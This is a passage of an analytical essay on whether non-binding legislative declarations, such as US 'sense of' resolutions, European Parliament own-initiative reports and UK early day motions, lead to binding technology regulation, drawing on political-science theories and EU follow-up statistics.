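# Whether symbolic legislative acknowledgments lead to binding technology regulation

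## What counts as a symbolic acknowledgment and what counts as binding regulation

A legislature can pass a binding law on a new technology, such as one that requires a company to test its product before sale and fines the company if it does not. It can also pass a statement recording its view that the technology is dangerous, or that some group deserves protection from it, without placing any legal limits on anyone. Parliaments have made such statements about climate change, cloning, the suffering of animals and the collection of personal data. Binding law sometimes followed within a few years, sometimes much later and sometimes not at all. Legislators now also make them about artificial intelligence (AI), both about the risk of a catastrophe and about the possible interests of AI systems themselves.

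A symbolic acknowledgment might have a *stepping-stone effect*, making later binding law more likely. It might instead have a *substitution effect*, making binding law less likely because it satisfies the demand for action or lets politicians claim credit for having acted. It might also make no difference to later law.

A *symbolic acknowledgment* is a formal statement by a legislature, or by many of its members, that a problem exists or matters. It creates no enforceable duty. *Binding regulation* is law that places enforceable duties on named actors, with a penalty or a court remedy. A statute under which companies "should consider" safety is not binding, since nobody can enforce it. *Regulatory capacity* is separate from both, and means the staff, budget, expertise, and powers to obtain information and enforce rules that a state has for a subject. Lawyers class symbolic acknowledgments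 as *soft law*, statements with which lawmaking bodies try to influence behaviour without binding anyone. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner have a theory of how such statements can influence behaviour.

### The main forms

The forms differ in who has to agree and in how much effort agreement takes.

| Form | Who acts | What it takes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple "sense of" resolution (US) | One chamber of Congress | Often only that nobody objects | None |
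| Concurrent "sense of" resolution (US) | Both chambers | The same, twice | None |
| "Sense of Congress" clause in a statute | Both chambers and the president | Passage of the whole statute | None |
| Findings in a statute | Both chambers and the president | Passage of the whole statute | No duty, but courts may consult them |
| Own-initiative report, or INI (EU) | European Parliament | Majority of votes cast | The Commission owes a written reply |
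| Legislative-initiative report, or INL (EU) | European Parliament | Majority of all members | The Commission owes a proposal or detailed reasons |
| Early day motion (UK) | Individual MPs | One MP to table it | None |
| Opposition-day motion (UK) | House of Commons | Majority of votes cast | None |
| State resolution to Congress (US) | One or both chambers of a state legislature | Usually a majority | None |
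| UN General Assembly declaration | Member states | Usually consensus | A recommendation |
| Open letter | Individual legislators | A signature | None |

A "sense of" resolution has no legal force because Congress never presents it to the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2019). It is also easy to pass. The Senate normally takes one up by unanimous consent, which means it passes if no senator objects, and the House has often used suspension of the rules, a shortcut for measures with wide support. Adoption therefore shows that few members objected to the text, but it is weaker evidence that a majority would accept the burdens of a law on the same subject.

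A resolution that has only been introduced shows even less, because until a chamber votes on it, it expresses the view of its sponsors alone. It also expires when the Congress in which it was introduced adjourns for good, according to the table of measures in the Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025).

Congress can also include a "sense of Congress" clause in a bill. The clause only expresses an opinion, even if the rest of the statute is binding. Senators have wide latitude to offer such clauses as amendments, while in the House the amendment must relate to the subject of the bill. *Findings*, the statements of fact that open many statutes, also impose no duty, although courts may consult them when interpreting the sections that do. When a finding and an enforceable duty first appear in the same statute, the finding cannot count as a step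 towards the duty, because Congress enacted both at once.

The Congressional Research Service reports that foreign governments search these texts for shifts in US policy, and that federal agencies monitor them because Congress may change the statute if an agency ignores them.

The European Parliament has more reason than most legislatures to make requests, because the right to introduce most EU legislation belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. *The European Parliament as legislator* (Ridley, 2021) describes own-initiative reports (INIs) as having no basis in the EU treaties and often mixing findings with requests to the Commission and others. A legislative own-initiative report (INL) only asks the Commission for a law, under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. It needs a majority of all members, so an absence works like a vote against. This higher threshold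 is reflected in the totals for the 2009–2014 term, when Parliament adopted 572 INIs and 19 INLs. For either kind, the 2025 rules of procedure require a committee to first get permission from the Conference of Presidents, which includes the leaders of the political groups (European Parliament, 2025).

The higher threshold of an absolute majority can weaken the text. In 2021 Parliament asked for a directive on the right to disconnect, meaning a worker's right to ignore work messages outside working hours. Ridley recounts that supporters needed opponents' votes to reach that majority, and that an amendment meant to win them over deferred to an agreement employers and unions were already carrying out. The Commission answered on time, but based its answer on the amendment and left the matter to employers and unions.

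An INL obliges the Commission to respond. Under the revised framework agreement that the European Parliament (2026) approved in March 2026, the Commission must reply in writing within three months to specific requests in any resolution. After an INL, it must also propose a law within a year, include one in the following year's work programme, or give detailed reasons for declining. In the press release *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission* (European Parliament, 2026), Sven Simon, who helped negotiate the text for Parliament, spoke of a "de facto right of initiative". That description is generous, because the Commission can still refuse. Ridley doubts that the courts would stop it, since the EU's Court of Justice has held, in a case about citizens' petitions for legislation, that the Commission keeps broad political discretion.

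In the British House of Commons, an early day motion is nominally a request for a debate on an unspecified day, but the House rarely debates one. Other MPs can add their signatures. Goodhind, in *MPs are Boycotting Early Day Motions*, counted 4,383 motions between December 2019 and June 2023 and found that 257 of the 650 MPs had neither tabled nor signed one, though some of those hold posts that keep them from signing. In a debate recorded in Parliament's official report, Hansard (2012), the MP Graham Evans put the cost at around £1 million a year for nearly 3,000 motions and complained about their subjects, which included the origins of Robin Hood and support for an asteroid that would wipe out the human race. David Heath, replying for the government, said that no number of signatures triggers a debate, despite what pressure groups tell their supporters.

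An opposition-day motion carries more weight because the House votes on it. Opposition parties choose the subject on 20 days in each session. *Written evidence from Dr Andrew Defty*, given to a Commons committee in 2018, explains that a motion that passes is a resolution, which expresses an opinion, and not an order, which requires action. By convention, governments took such resolutions seriously and occasionally changed policy. But few motions passed. In the Parliament elected in 2010, the House agreed to between five and seven a session, most of them uncontentious. After the 2017 election, the government stopped voting against these motions and let 17 in a row go uncontested, promising a ministerial statement within 12 weeks of each debate. Defty suspected that ministers would feel less obliged to respond to motions they had not opposed. If he was right, an acknowledgment can lose much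 of its force when it becomes easy to pass, even if its legal status stays the same.

US state legislatures pass resolutions on matters they have no power to decide, and often address them to Congress, which does not have to respond. In February 2007, for example, both chambers of Vermont's legislature called for an orderly withdrawal of American forces from Iraq, according to *Non-binding resolution*, doc.surf's copy of a Wikipedia article.

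The UN General Assembly is a body of governments, with one vote for each of the 193 member states, rather than a legislature. The Institute of International Law (1987) concluded that the UN Charter gives the Assembly no power to enact rules that bind states in their dealings with one another. Its recommendations can still contribute to the development and codification of international law. The Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, and The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* attributes the lack of legal obligations in many UN texts to the vague wording that negotiators use to get everyone to agree.

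An open letter from legislators is weaker than any text a chamber adopts, because its signatories speak only for themselves. Early day motions are close to open letters, and the MP Robert Halfon, who supports them, proposed in the 2012 debate to rename them a book of petitions.

All of these forms can also be used to oppose regulation, so anyone counting declarations on a subject has to check which position each one takes. Congress can urge an agency not to act, and in 1997 the Senate used the Byrd-Hagel resolution to oppose a climate treaty before negotiators had finished it. The UK Parliament's *Early Day Motions* explains that MPs use one type of early day motion, the "prayer", to object to delegated legislation. *New Parliament-Commission Framework Agreement* (Wahl, 2026) highlights that the European Parliament's 2026 agreement now expressly covers requests to amend or repeal existing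 law.

### A ladder of outcomes

Whether an acknowledgment "led to" anything depends on what counts as something. Outcomes fall on a ladder with five rungs:

1. **Nothing.** No official act follows.
2. **A study or committee.** Somebody has the task of finding out more, usually for a limited time.
3. **A body with staff and budget.** The state employs people whose continuing job is the subject.
4. **Reporting duties.** Named actors must disclose information to an agency or to the public.
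5. **Enforceable duties with penalties.** Named actors must do something or refrain from it, and a regulator or court can act against those who do not comply.

A reporting duty backed by a fine meets the definition of binding regulation, but it ranks one level below rules that restrict the underlying conduct. Legislatures sometimes skip levels, and nothing obliges them to move to a higher one.

Institutional capacity, such as staff and funding, can grow without binding duties. Either chamber of Congress can set up a select committee by simple resolution. The UN General Assembly can create subsidiary bodies under Article 22 of the Charter, and the European Parliament can propose a pilot project, a small item of trial spending, alongside an INL. In Canada, House of Commons resolutions do not bind the government or require it to act, according to a ruling in the House of Commons of Canada's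 *Selected Decisions of Speaker Geoff Regan 2015*. Taylor (2026) complains in *Non-binding motions* that Canadian governments have nonetheless spent billions and built whole bureaucracies on the basis of such motions, without any authorising law. Taylor opposes the practice, and a cabinet that wanted a programme might well have built it without the motion. Even so, a non-binding motion can lead to new staff and spending before any binding duties exist, and those duties may never follow.

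A law can also impose duties without providing the capacity to enforce them. A statute may require firms to file safety reports but leave the agency with nobody to read them. Even a clear deadline achieves little if nobody enforces it. In one count that Ridley cites, the Commission met its three-month limit for only 11% of the specific legislative requests. Any assessment of what followed a declaration therefore has to examine duties and capacity separately.

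### Three obstacles to inference

Even when a parliament declares a technology dangerous and regulates it four years later, the declaration may not have led to the law. This can happen for three reasons.

The declaration and the law may have a common cause. A scandal, a movement or a scientific report may lead legislators to make a declaration and then pass a law they would have passed without it. Heath told the Commons in 2012 that ministers treat early day motions as "barometers of opinion", and a barometer registers a coming storm without causing it. In 2009, for example, the Labour government changed its policy on the rights of Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers who serve in the British Army, after the House passed a Liberal Democrat opposition-day motion. Defty notes that a high-profile publicity campaign accompanied the motion, and in the 2012 debate the MP Bob Russell mentioned early day motions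 of his own on the same cause. The campaign could explain both the motions and the new policy. The vote may have added some pressure, since governments dislike losing, but the sequence of events alone cannot show how much.

A law may also have been in preparation before the declaration was made. Drafting a statute can take years and a declaration can take weeks, so a declaration made halfway through the drafting will come out first even if none of the drafters reads it. The right to disconnect shows how hard it can be to tell whether a declaration influenced a law. France regulated the matter in 2016, five years before the European Parliament asked for a directive. By the time Ridley wrote, six member states had rules and two more were amending theirs. Ridley, relying on the EU agency Eurofound, says that Parliament's proposals inspired the recent national initiatives. That could be true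 of the latest ones but not of the French law. Identifying which laws the proposals could have influenced requires the dates on which drafting began as well as the dates of adoption.

People tend to remember the declarations that succeeded. When colleagues mocked early day motions in 2012, Sir Peter Bottomley replied that one he had signed had helped get a man off death row in Florida, and that another had helped extend a vaccination programme to cover genital warts. Both claims may be right, but he picked only two examples, when MPs had tabled nearly 3,000 motions in a year and few of the others had anyone to defend them. A historian who starts from a law and traces its origins also selects for declarations that succeeded.

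Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Take 1,000 declarations and 40 laws, with a declaration before 36 of the laws. Counting back from the laws, 90% had a declaration before them. Counting forward from the declarations, and matching each law to one of them, a law followed 3.6%. Neither figure measures an effect. The effect is a difference between two chances, for the same legislature at the same time:

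effect = P(law if it makes the declaration) − P(law if it does not)

A positive result is a stepping-stone effect, and a negative result is a substitution effect. If the law would have passed in 3.6% of cases without a declaration, the effect is zero, however many laws followed one. Nobody can observe the same legislature both with and without a declaration, so researchers have to rely on comparisons of places that are similar in most other respects, on experiments, and on case histories detailed enough to show who was drafting what, and when.

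## Theories of why an acknowledgment might lead to law or replace it

An acknowledgment has no legal force, so it can affect later law only through how people react to it. Officials may expect a law and prepare for it. Legislators may find the subject harder to drop. Voters may feel reassured, or lobbyists may cite the text as a reason to wait. There are theories about each reaction, but most concern treaties or regulatory agencies and need some adjustment before they apply to a parliamentary resolution.

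### Information about future law

Gersen and Posner (2008) argue in *Soft Law* that congressional resolutions show the public and other institutions what Congress believes about the world and what it intends and prefers. Knowing its intentions and preferences helps them predict future hard law.

The first kind of learning is *signalling*. A legislature knows better than outsiders how willing it is to regulate, so when it passes a resolution, a company may conclude that a statute is now more likely and hire compliance staff early. The company then has less reason to fight a statute and may even want one, so that its competitors have to bear the same cost. This would be a stepping-stone effect. But early compliance might also shrink the problem until legislators lose interest in it, which would be a substitution effect. The theory explains why people react to a resolution, but not whether their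 reaction makes a law more or less likely.

It also depends on people believing the signal. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender and receiver want similar things. For example, a legislature and an agency that both want to avoid the trouble of a new statute have reason to be frank with each other. But a legislator who mainly wants applause gains from sounding determined whether or not a bill is coming, so a sensible agency will discount what that legislator says.

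Suppose that 300 of 1,000 hypothetical legislatures are committed to regulating a technology, and that 90% of those pass a resolution about it. If the resolution is easy to pass, 60% of the uncommitted legislatures also pass it, compared with only 10% if it is hard to pass.

| | Easy resolution | Costly resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Committed legislatures that pass it | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Uncommitted legislatures that pass it | 420 of 700 | 70 of 700 |
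| Chance that a legislature that passes it is committed | 39% | 79% |
| Chance that a legislature that does not pass it is committed | 10% | 5% |

The 39% comes from Bayes' rule:

P(committed | passes) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

An observer who knew nothing about a legislature would have put the chance at 30%, so the easy resolution hardly changes the estimate. Even if all 300 committed legislatures passed it, the figure would rise only to 42%. The estimate depends mainly on how many uncommitted legislatures decline to pass the resolution. Some will decline if it takes up scarce floor time, and more will if it names an industry and a date, because members who dislike the coming law can no longer vote for the text in good conscience. Organised opposition has a similar effect, since voting for the resolution then makes enemies.

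A resolution can predict regulation without causing it. Suppose every committed legislature later regulates, with or without a resolution, and no uncommitted one does. Then 79% of the legislatures that passed the difficult resolution regulate, compared with 5% of those that did not. The gap is about 75 percentage points, but the resolution has no effect, because prior commitment causes both the resolution and the law. With the easy resolution, the gap would be only about 29 points. So the better a resolution signals commitment, the more it will look like a cause to someone who only compares legislatures that passed one with those that did not.

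Signalling can affect later law only if somebody responds to the signal. If a resolution surprises everyone but companies' compliance spending, their share prices and agencies' plans all stay the same, it has failed as a signal. This test works only for unexpected resolutions, because people will already have adjusted to one they expected.

The second kind of learning is *epistemic guidance*, in which people treat the legislature's statement as evidence that the problem is real. A committee that has heard witnesses and read studies may know more than an official in another department, so the official can reasonably defer to it. The official might then act under existing powers or support a bill, even without expecting the legislature to do anything more. Deferring makes sense only if the legislature investigated the problem itself, because a text copied from an advocacy group adds no evidence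 to what the group had already published. If officials respond just as strongly to a copied text as to one that followed months of hearings, they are probably responding to political pressure rather than evidence.

### Attention, consistency and drafting

Legislatures face far more problems than they have time for. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how US federal officials take up some subjects and not others. He described three largely independent streams: problems that people want the government to address, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Change becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a short "policy window".

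An acknowledgment can help to establish that something is a problem and may reveal some political support, but it usually contains no proposal. On Kingdon's account, it should help most where specialists already have a workable proposal, and do little where nobody knows what a law would contain. Kingdon also observed that a policy window can close because participants feel they have dealt with the matter, even when they have not. Passing a resolution could give them that feeling, so the theory also allows for an acknowledgment to replace a law. This mechanism is easier to check than most because hearings, bills and staff time can be counted. If they peaked before the resolution and fell after it, the resolution probably marked the high point of attention rather than creating it.

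An acknowledgment may also lead to law because campaigners can hold legislators to their earlier words. If a member votes for a text that calls a practice intolerable and later faces a bill to ban it, campaigners can quote the text, and the member must support the bill, explain the change of mind or accept some damage to their reputation. This pressure depends on a named person and a statement that is hard to reconcile with opposing the bill. A resolution passed by unanimous consent records no individual votes, and a member who has agreed only that a problem "deserves attention" can vote against every bill on the subject without contradiction. Elections also weaken the pressure by removing some of the members who supported the text.

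An acknowledgment's lack of legal force further weakens the pressure to act consistently with it. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), a review of research on international agreements, reports the common view that states use binding language to show they are serious, because breaking a binding promise does more harm to their reputation. By the same reasoning, a legislature that chooses a non-binding form can back out with less harm to its reputation. To test whether consistency matters at all, a researcher could compare members who signed an acknowledgment with members who held the same views beforehand but did not sign. If both groups support the later bill at the same rate, signing had no effect.

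Finally, an acknowledgment can serve as a draft of later law. Negotiators agree on definitions and principles while nothing is at stake, get used to them and later move them into a binding text. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call soft law designed for this purpose a "way station to harder legalization", but add that soft law is often preferable on its own terms. It is quicker to negotiate, easier to revise and less of a threat to national sovereignty. Its defenders also say that it lets states aim higher, because they need not worry about enforcement. This makes the text harder to convert into law, since states may have accepted the most ambitious passages only because they did not expect to have to obey them.

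Shaffer and Pollack describe a case in which declarations were followed by a binding convention. The EU and other governments wanted to protect cultural policies, such as support for national film industries, from challenges under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). They first obtained a declaration from the Council of Europe, then a non-binding declaration from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 2001, and then a binding UNESCO convention in 2005. The declarations may well have made the convention easier to negotiate, but the governments had the same motive from the start, which could account for all three texts. The convention was also weak on dispute settlement, the issue that mattered most to these governments. It provides only for voluntary conciliation, while WTO panels issue rulings.

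The precautionary principle had more difficulty becoming binding law. It holds, roughly, that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious environmental harm. The UN General Assembly endorsed it in 1982, and governments did so again in the Rio Declaration of 1992. When the EU invoked the principle to defend restrictions on hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops, the United States opposed its recognition, and WTO panels declined to decide whether it had become binding customary law. Shaffer and Pollack think the panels may have held back the principle's development.

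The drafting mechanism leaves evidence in the later law's wording. If the law uses the acknowledgment's definitions and its drafters had no other source for them, the acknowledgment influenced at least the law's content. It probably did not if the law uses different concepts or if both texts copy an older one. Shared wording does not show that the law would not have passed without the acknowledgment.

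### Reassurance, credit and obstruction

The political scientist Murray Edelman made the classic argument for a substitution effect. Edelman (1960), in *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, asked why large groups often stay quiet about policies that affect them. He considered "apathy" a poor answer because it is a state of mind that nobody can observe. He proposed that a group can also be quiet because it is satisfied, either with resources (goods or freedom to act) or with symbols suggesting that somebody is keeping a threat under control.

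Edelman developed the contrast in a 1964 book, which the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in Econlib's *a must read* (2010). Small, organised groups with precise information tend to pursue tangible resources and get them. Large, unorganised groups with inexact information tend to respond to symbols. Officials therefore make a visible gesture, and the public stops pressing because it cannot tell whether the gesture worked. The organised groups then negotiate the details. Edelman even claimed that the laws that do least to redistribute resources usually get the most publicity.

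In *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, Edelman (1973) argued that symbolic acts should satisfy the public in place of substantive ones when many people are anxious and the facts are ambiguous. Customers who would protest if an electricity company raised its prices on its own accept the same rise from a public commission, because they cannot know what the price would otherwise have been. People worried about ecological catastrophe felt they had won when pollution laws passed, although it was usually unclear whether there was the money or the will to enforce them. Edelman thought that the most powerful symbols come from people who believe in them, so none of this requires bad faith.

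Nearly all of Edelman's examples are statutes and agencies. These reassure people because someone appears to be protecting them, but a resolution assigns no one to do so. Edelman's evidence therefore better explains why binding duties can exist without the capacity to enforce them than why a declaration would prevent a law. Edelman also described symbols that arouse people, above all messages that a feared threat is growing. A resolution that calls a danger real and urgent looks more like one of these. It seems likely to calm people only if it also gives the impression that the government has the danger under control.

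Edelman thought people are hard to mislead about what happens to them directly. Black residents of American cities, for example, judged progress towards equality by their daily lives, whatever civil rights laws had passed. Reassurance should therefore work best on remote or technical risks, which people cannot check from experience. If donations, letters and protests by people who had heard of an acknowledgment held steady or rose afterwards, that would count against the theory. Experimenters can also test it by telling people about a weak measure and then asking whether they still want a strong one.

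It is less clear how to tell a symbolic measure from a substantial one. Kling applied Edelman's theory to the consumer finance agency that Elizabeth Warren was then helping to set up, and predicted that banks would extract money more efficiently with Warren in place. A reader asked why the banks were fighting Warren, then. Another replied that they might only be pretending to. If the theory is confirmed whether or not the banks fight, it doesn't predict anything. Opponents' spending is better evidence than their statements, because few companies will spend heavily to stop a measure they think is empty.

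In *Congress* (1974), David Mayhew worked out how legislators would behave if they cared only about re-election. They would advertise their names, claim credit for particular benefits to their constituents, and take positions, which means making public statements that voters like. Voters can see a position at once, but they may not see a law's effects for years and can rarely trace them to one member. Drafting a statute is also hard work and makes enemies. A resolution therefore gives a member much of the electoral benefit with far less effort and conflict, which leaves little reason to pursue a law as well.

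A law could still follow, because the legislators Mayhew describes would gladly vote for a popular bill as another way to take a position. But they would have little reason to make sure that the bill was well drafted or that the agency had enough staff to apply it. Mayhew's argument is therefore at least as much a reason to expect weak statutes as to expect none.

The evidence for Mayhew's theory of position-taking has two problems. First, researchers, including Mayhew, have found it difficult to show systematically that the positions members take affect election results, according to *Position-Taking and Electoral Accountability in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Carson and Bovitz 2006). Most of the research also examines roll-call votes, according to *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, and many resolutions pass without one. Second, the concept is too easily applied to different kinds of measures.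 *David Mayhew's Congress* (Hurley 2002) points out that scholars have classed measures as symbolic because they passed by wide margins, but have also classed measures as symbolic when their sponsors knew they would fail. If everything counts as position-taking, no finding can contradict the theory. A fairer test is what sponsors do after their resolution passes. Sponsors who then spend months negotiating a bill and finding money for an agency, with no audience, are not behaving like Mayhew's position-takers.

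Some people promote soft law to weaken hard law. Shaffer and Pollack argue that the two are often "antagonists", and criticise other scholars for treating them only as alternatives or partners. They stress that a legal text has no effect by itself, so it matters who promoted it and why. In the dispute over genetically modified food, the EU sought non-binding provisions on precaution in the Codex Alimentarius, an international body that sets food standards, hoping to influence how WTO panels would apply binding trade rules. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) found a similar pattern in international security, where soft-law statements about humanitarian intervention helped to obscure long-standing rules on the use of force.

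Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to support each other when powerful states agree, and to work against each other when those states disagree about who should bear the costs. Governments that cannot get a new binding rule, or are unsure what they want, fall back on soft law.

In most of these cases the hard law already existed. To use soft law to prevent a new law, opponents who see a bill coming must also offer a declaration or a voluntary scheme as a reason to wait. The amendment on the right to disconnect worked roughly like this, since it gave the Commission grounds for leaving the matter to employers and unions. Sponsorship records are usually public, so they can help test whether obstruction explains an acknowledgment. Obstruction is a good explanation if the acknowledgment's sponsors later oppose the binding bill and cite the acknowledgment as their reason, but a poor one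 if the bill's supporters wrote the acknowledgment and the bill's opponents fought it.

### Features that should make a difference

If these theories are right, six features of an acknowledgment and its setting should help to predict what follows.

| Feature | Why it should matter |
|---|---|
| A named addressee | Critics know whom to ask what happened |
| A deadline | Inaction becomes visible on a known date |
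| A draft text | Much of the work is done, and members can see who would pay |
| An institution that must reply | The subject returns to the agenda, and a refusal needs reasons |
| Organised beneficiaries | Somebody can tell resources from symbols and keeps pressing |
| Concentrated opponents | Passage against their resistance is a stronger signal, but they will also fight the law |

The first four features are properties of the text or of the procedure behind it. A legislature that already intends to regulate is more likely to set a deadline and attach a draft, so these features may only reflect an existing commitment. A deadline set by standing rules, such as the time limit for the Commission's reply to the European Parliament, is more useful to a researcher because the resolution's drafters did not choose it.

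Organised beneficiaries matter most after the vote, when general interest fades. Opposition is harder to gauge, because opponents may not appear until the duties are concrete. Shaffer and Pollack quote an account of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which governments negotiated for years without any involvement from India's consumer movement. Once the agreement's implications became clear in 1993, rallies in India drew as many as 500,000 people. A resolution may therefore pass without dissent because nobody opposes it, or because it is so vague that future opponents have not yet noticed it.

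## How often formal requests for legislation are followed by legislation

The European Parliament is a good case for measuring how often declarations lead to laws, because it addresses its requests to a single institution, the Commission, which has to reply in writing. Researchers can therefore compare what Parliament asked for with what the Commission promised and then did.

### Requests made before 2019

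The best-known finding is that about a third of requests succeed. Maurer and Wolf (2020) studied Parliament's use of both its instruments since 1993: the ordinary own-initiative report (INI) and the rarer legislative-initiative report (INL). According to a text on Parltrack, a database of Parliament's documents, they found that only a third of Parliament's initiative procedures were successful. Ridley makes a narrower claim, that the Commission fully implemented a third of the legislative requests Parliament made in the 2009–2014 term.

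These two versions measure different things because one report can contain many requests. If the Commission carries out three out of ten, the implementation rate is 30%, but the report as a whole could count as a success or a failure. Neither version measures how many laws are passed, because the Commission can only propose laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must adopt a proposal before it becomes law.

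Once the Commission makes a proposal, though, it usually becomes law. According to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, which covers the 2019–2024 term, 415 legislative files ended in a signed act and the Commission withdrew 43 proposals, so about nine in ten completed files became law. Some take a very long time. The Council blocked a directive on women on company boards for ten years, and governments twice rejected provisional deals on coordinating social security. But most failed requests fail earlier, because the Commission never makes a proposal.

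A third seems a rather good success rate for requests that bind nobody. Maurer and Wolf themselves called own-initiative reports a widely underestimated tool for shaping the EU's agenda. The committee that requested their study went on to argue for giving Parliament its own right to propose laws, and a low success rate would support that argument.

Remáč and colleagues (2020), in a study for Parliament's research service, looked at requests made between January 2017 and May 2019. Theirs is the count in which the Commission met its three-month deadline for only 11% of specific legislative requests. Ridley reports that the Commission replied to 66% of these requests, and that it carried out the action promised in its replies in 56% of cases. If the 56% refers only to requests that received a reply, and every reply promised something, the share of all requests that led to a promised action is:

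0.66 × 0.56 ≈ 0.37

The true share would be lower, since some replies must have been refusals. This is close to the one third found for 2009–2014, but the two studies used different definitions and the match may be a coincidence. The 56% may also understate eventual action, because Remáč and colleagues published about a year after the last requests they covered, which gave the Commission little time to prepare anything complicated.

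If costly signals carry more weight, the Commission should take an INL more seriously than an INI, because an INL is harder to pass. Ridley, citing earlier work by Maurer and Wolf, reports no clear evidence that it does. But Parliament adopted only 19 INLs in the 2009–2014 term, so even a sizeable advantage for INLs would be hard to detect. If the true success rate were a third, we would expect about six successes, and chance alone would often produce anything from four to eight. If it were one half, we would expect nine or ten.

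Remáč and colleagues also concluded that clear and specific instructions may make a request more likely to be carried out. Ridley calls this "unremarkable". The finding fits the idea that a draft text helps, although members may also write more precisely when they know the Commission is receptive.

### The promise of 2019

When Ursula von der Leyen sought Parliament's support to become president of the Commission in 2019, she pledged to answer every INL with a legislative act, provided the act respected "proportionality, subsidiarity and better law-making principles". That condition left the Commission some grounds for refusing, since subsidiarity means leaving a matter to the member states unless the EU can handle it better.

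Three years later, the Commission reported that it had kept its word. In the debate recorded in the European Parliament's *Правото на инициатива на Парламента* (2022), Commission vice-president Maroš Šefčovič said that Parliament had adopted 18 INLs so far that term and that the Commission had answered all of them, 17 positively. The exception was a request for a contingency plan for the EU's long-term budget, a plan no longer needed once the budget had passed. He added that the Commission had delivered almost all the legislative acts requested, "with 90% already adopted".

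Parliament largely agreed. Paulo Rangel, who was steering the report under debate, said that the Commission had honoured the commitment with one or two understandable exceptions. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Parliament's right of initiative*, Parliament then adopted the resolution by 420 votes to 117, stating that until 2019 the Commission had not followed up most INLs adopted since 2011 with an appropriate proposal. Parliament had reason to complain, so its acceptance that the Commission's follow-up had improved is better evidence than the Commission's own figures.

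In his 90% figure, Šefčovič was probably counting proposals the Commission had "adopted", which in EU usage means formally approved and sent to Parliament and the Council. Nine-tenths of the requested acts cannot have become law by the time he spoke. At least six of the 18 INLs were then less than seven months old, judging by those listed in *European Commission follow-up to European Parliament requests 2022-2024* (Jansen, Torlai and colleagues, 2024), and EU legislation took 20 months on average from proposal to signature in that term.

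Even if the 90% figure counts only proposals, the Commission would have responded remarkably quickly. Unless the older resolutions asked for far more acts than the newer ones, it must have answered some requests with a proposal within months, which would have been easiest if it had already started drafting.

Parliament also began making requests more often, adopting almost as many INLs in the first three years of the new term as in all of 2009–2014. EIPA's *The European Parliament and the Right of Initiative* (2021) attributes the increase to von der Leyen's greater openness to them. If Parliament asks more often when it expects the Commission to agree, the requests made after 2019 differ from earlier ones, and that difference could account for some of the improvement in the success rate.

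Jansen and colleagues' study is the third edition of the series that includes Remáč and colleagues' study. According to the European Parliament, the study checks both how the Commission responded to each resolution and whether it fulfilled the commitments it made. For INLs, the study lists the legislative requests and their follow-up. This tests the 2019 promise better than a count of positive replies, because a positive reply may not lead to a proposal. Šefčovič's figures are good evidence that the Commission began answering differently, but weaker evidence that it began proposing laws it would not otherwise have proposed.

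In 2024 Šefčovič renewed the Commission's promise for the next term in *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate* and added that commissioners would discuss these resolutions with Parliament's committees in "structured dialogues".

### The right to disconnect

Parliament's January 2021 request for a right to disconnect shows how much the findings depend on what researchers count. It was well prepared by the standards of such requests. Parliament attached a complete draft directive that built on existing EU labour law and took its definition of working time from the Working Time Directive. It stressed the urgency of the matter in both the draft and the resolution.

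The amendment that won over the last votes went against the request for legislation by deferring to a 2020 agreement between employers and unions. That agreement only recommended avoiding out-of-hours contact and paying for it when it happened. The Commission relied on the amendment in its formal reply and again in an action plan on social rights, which described carrying out the agreement as something Parliament itself had recommended "as a first step". The plan also repeated the promise to answer INLs with legislation.

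The request counts as a success by some measures. The Commission replied within three months, which it had rarely done between 2017 and 2019. Šefčovič must also have counted the reply among the 17 positive ones, since the only exception concerned the budget. But the Commission had proposed nothing when Ridley wrote at the end of 2021, and Ridley called its response disappointing.

By 2021 Belgium, Greece, Italy, Slovakia and Spain had followed France in making their own rules. The European Parliament's request may have inspired the most recent national measures, but the pandemic probably prompted both. Lockdowns moved office work into people's homes and made the problem obvious to Parliament and national governments at the same time, so several countries might have legislated even if Parliament had never voted.

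### Counting forwards and backwards

Counting the laws that had an earlier resolution, instead of the requests that led to laws, can give a very different picture of the same parliament. In the 2009–2014 term Parliament adopted 591 INIs and INLs, while Parliament and the Council concluded 495 acts under the ordinary legislative procedure. With nearly 600 resolutions in five years, Parliament probably mentioned almost every subject of EU law. Even if a historian found an earlier resolution on the same subject for 90% of the acts, or about 446 of them, this would not be strong evidence of influence, because Parliament could produce the same figure by passing resolutions about almost everything.

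The share of resolutions followed by legislation also depends on which resolutions are counted. Jansen and colleagues list 63 from the foreign affairs committee alone, including annual reports on Serbia and Montenegro and a text on relations with Japan. Most of these were unlikely to produce a statute, so including them lowers the success rate. Remáč and colleagues avoided much of this problem by reporting results for specific legislative requests.

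INLs, by contrast, could nearly all succeed and still be the source of only a small share of EU laws. Adding the seven later INLs that Jansen and colleagues list to Šefčovič's 18 gives about 25 for the 2019–2024 term, when the Commission made 468 legislative proposals. Even if every INL had produced its own proposal, these would make up only about 5% of the total.

A small share of all legislation doesn't necessarily mean that an institution is weak, however. The Commission has a near monopoly on proposing laws, but Ridley cites research by Kreppel and Oztas which found that only around 40% of the legislation adopted reflects the priorities announced in its president's annual speech and its work programme.

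### Other legislatures

The closest comparison within the EU is the European Citizens' Initiative, through which members of the public can ask the Commission for a law. *From Petition to Policy* (2026) examines the ten successful initiatives, which critics say have had little effect on legislation. An initiative counts as successful if its organisers collect enough signatures, which entitles them to an answer but not to a law.

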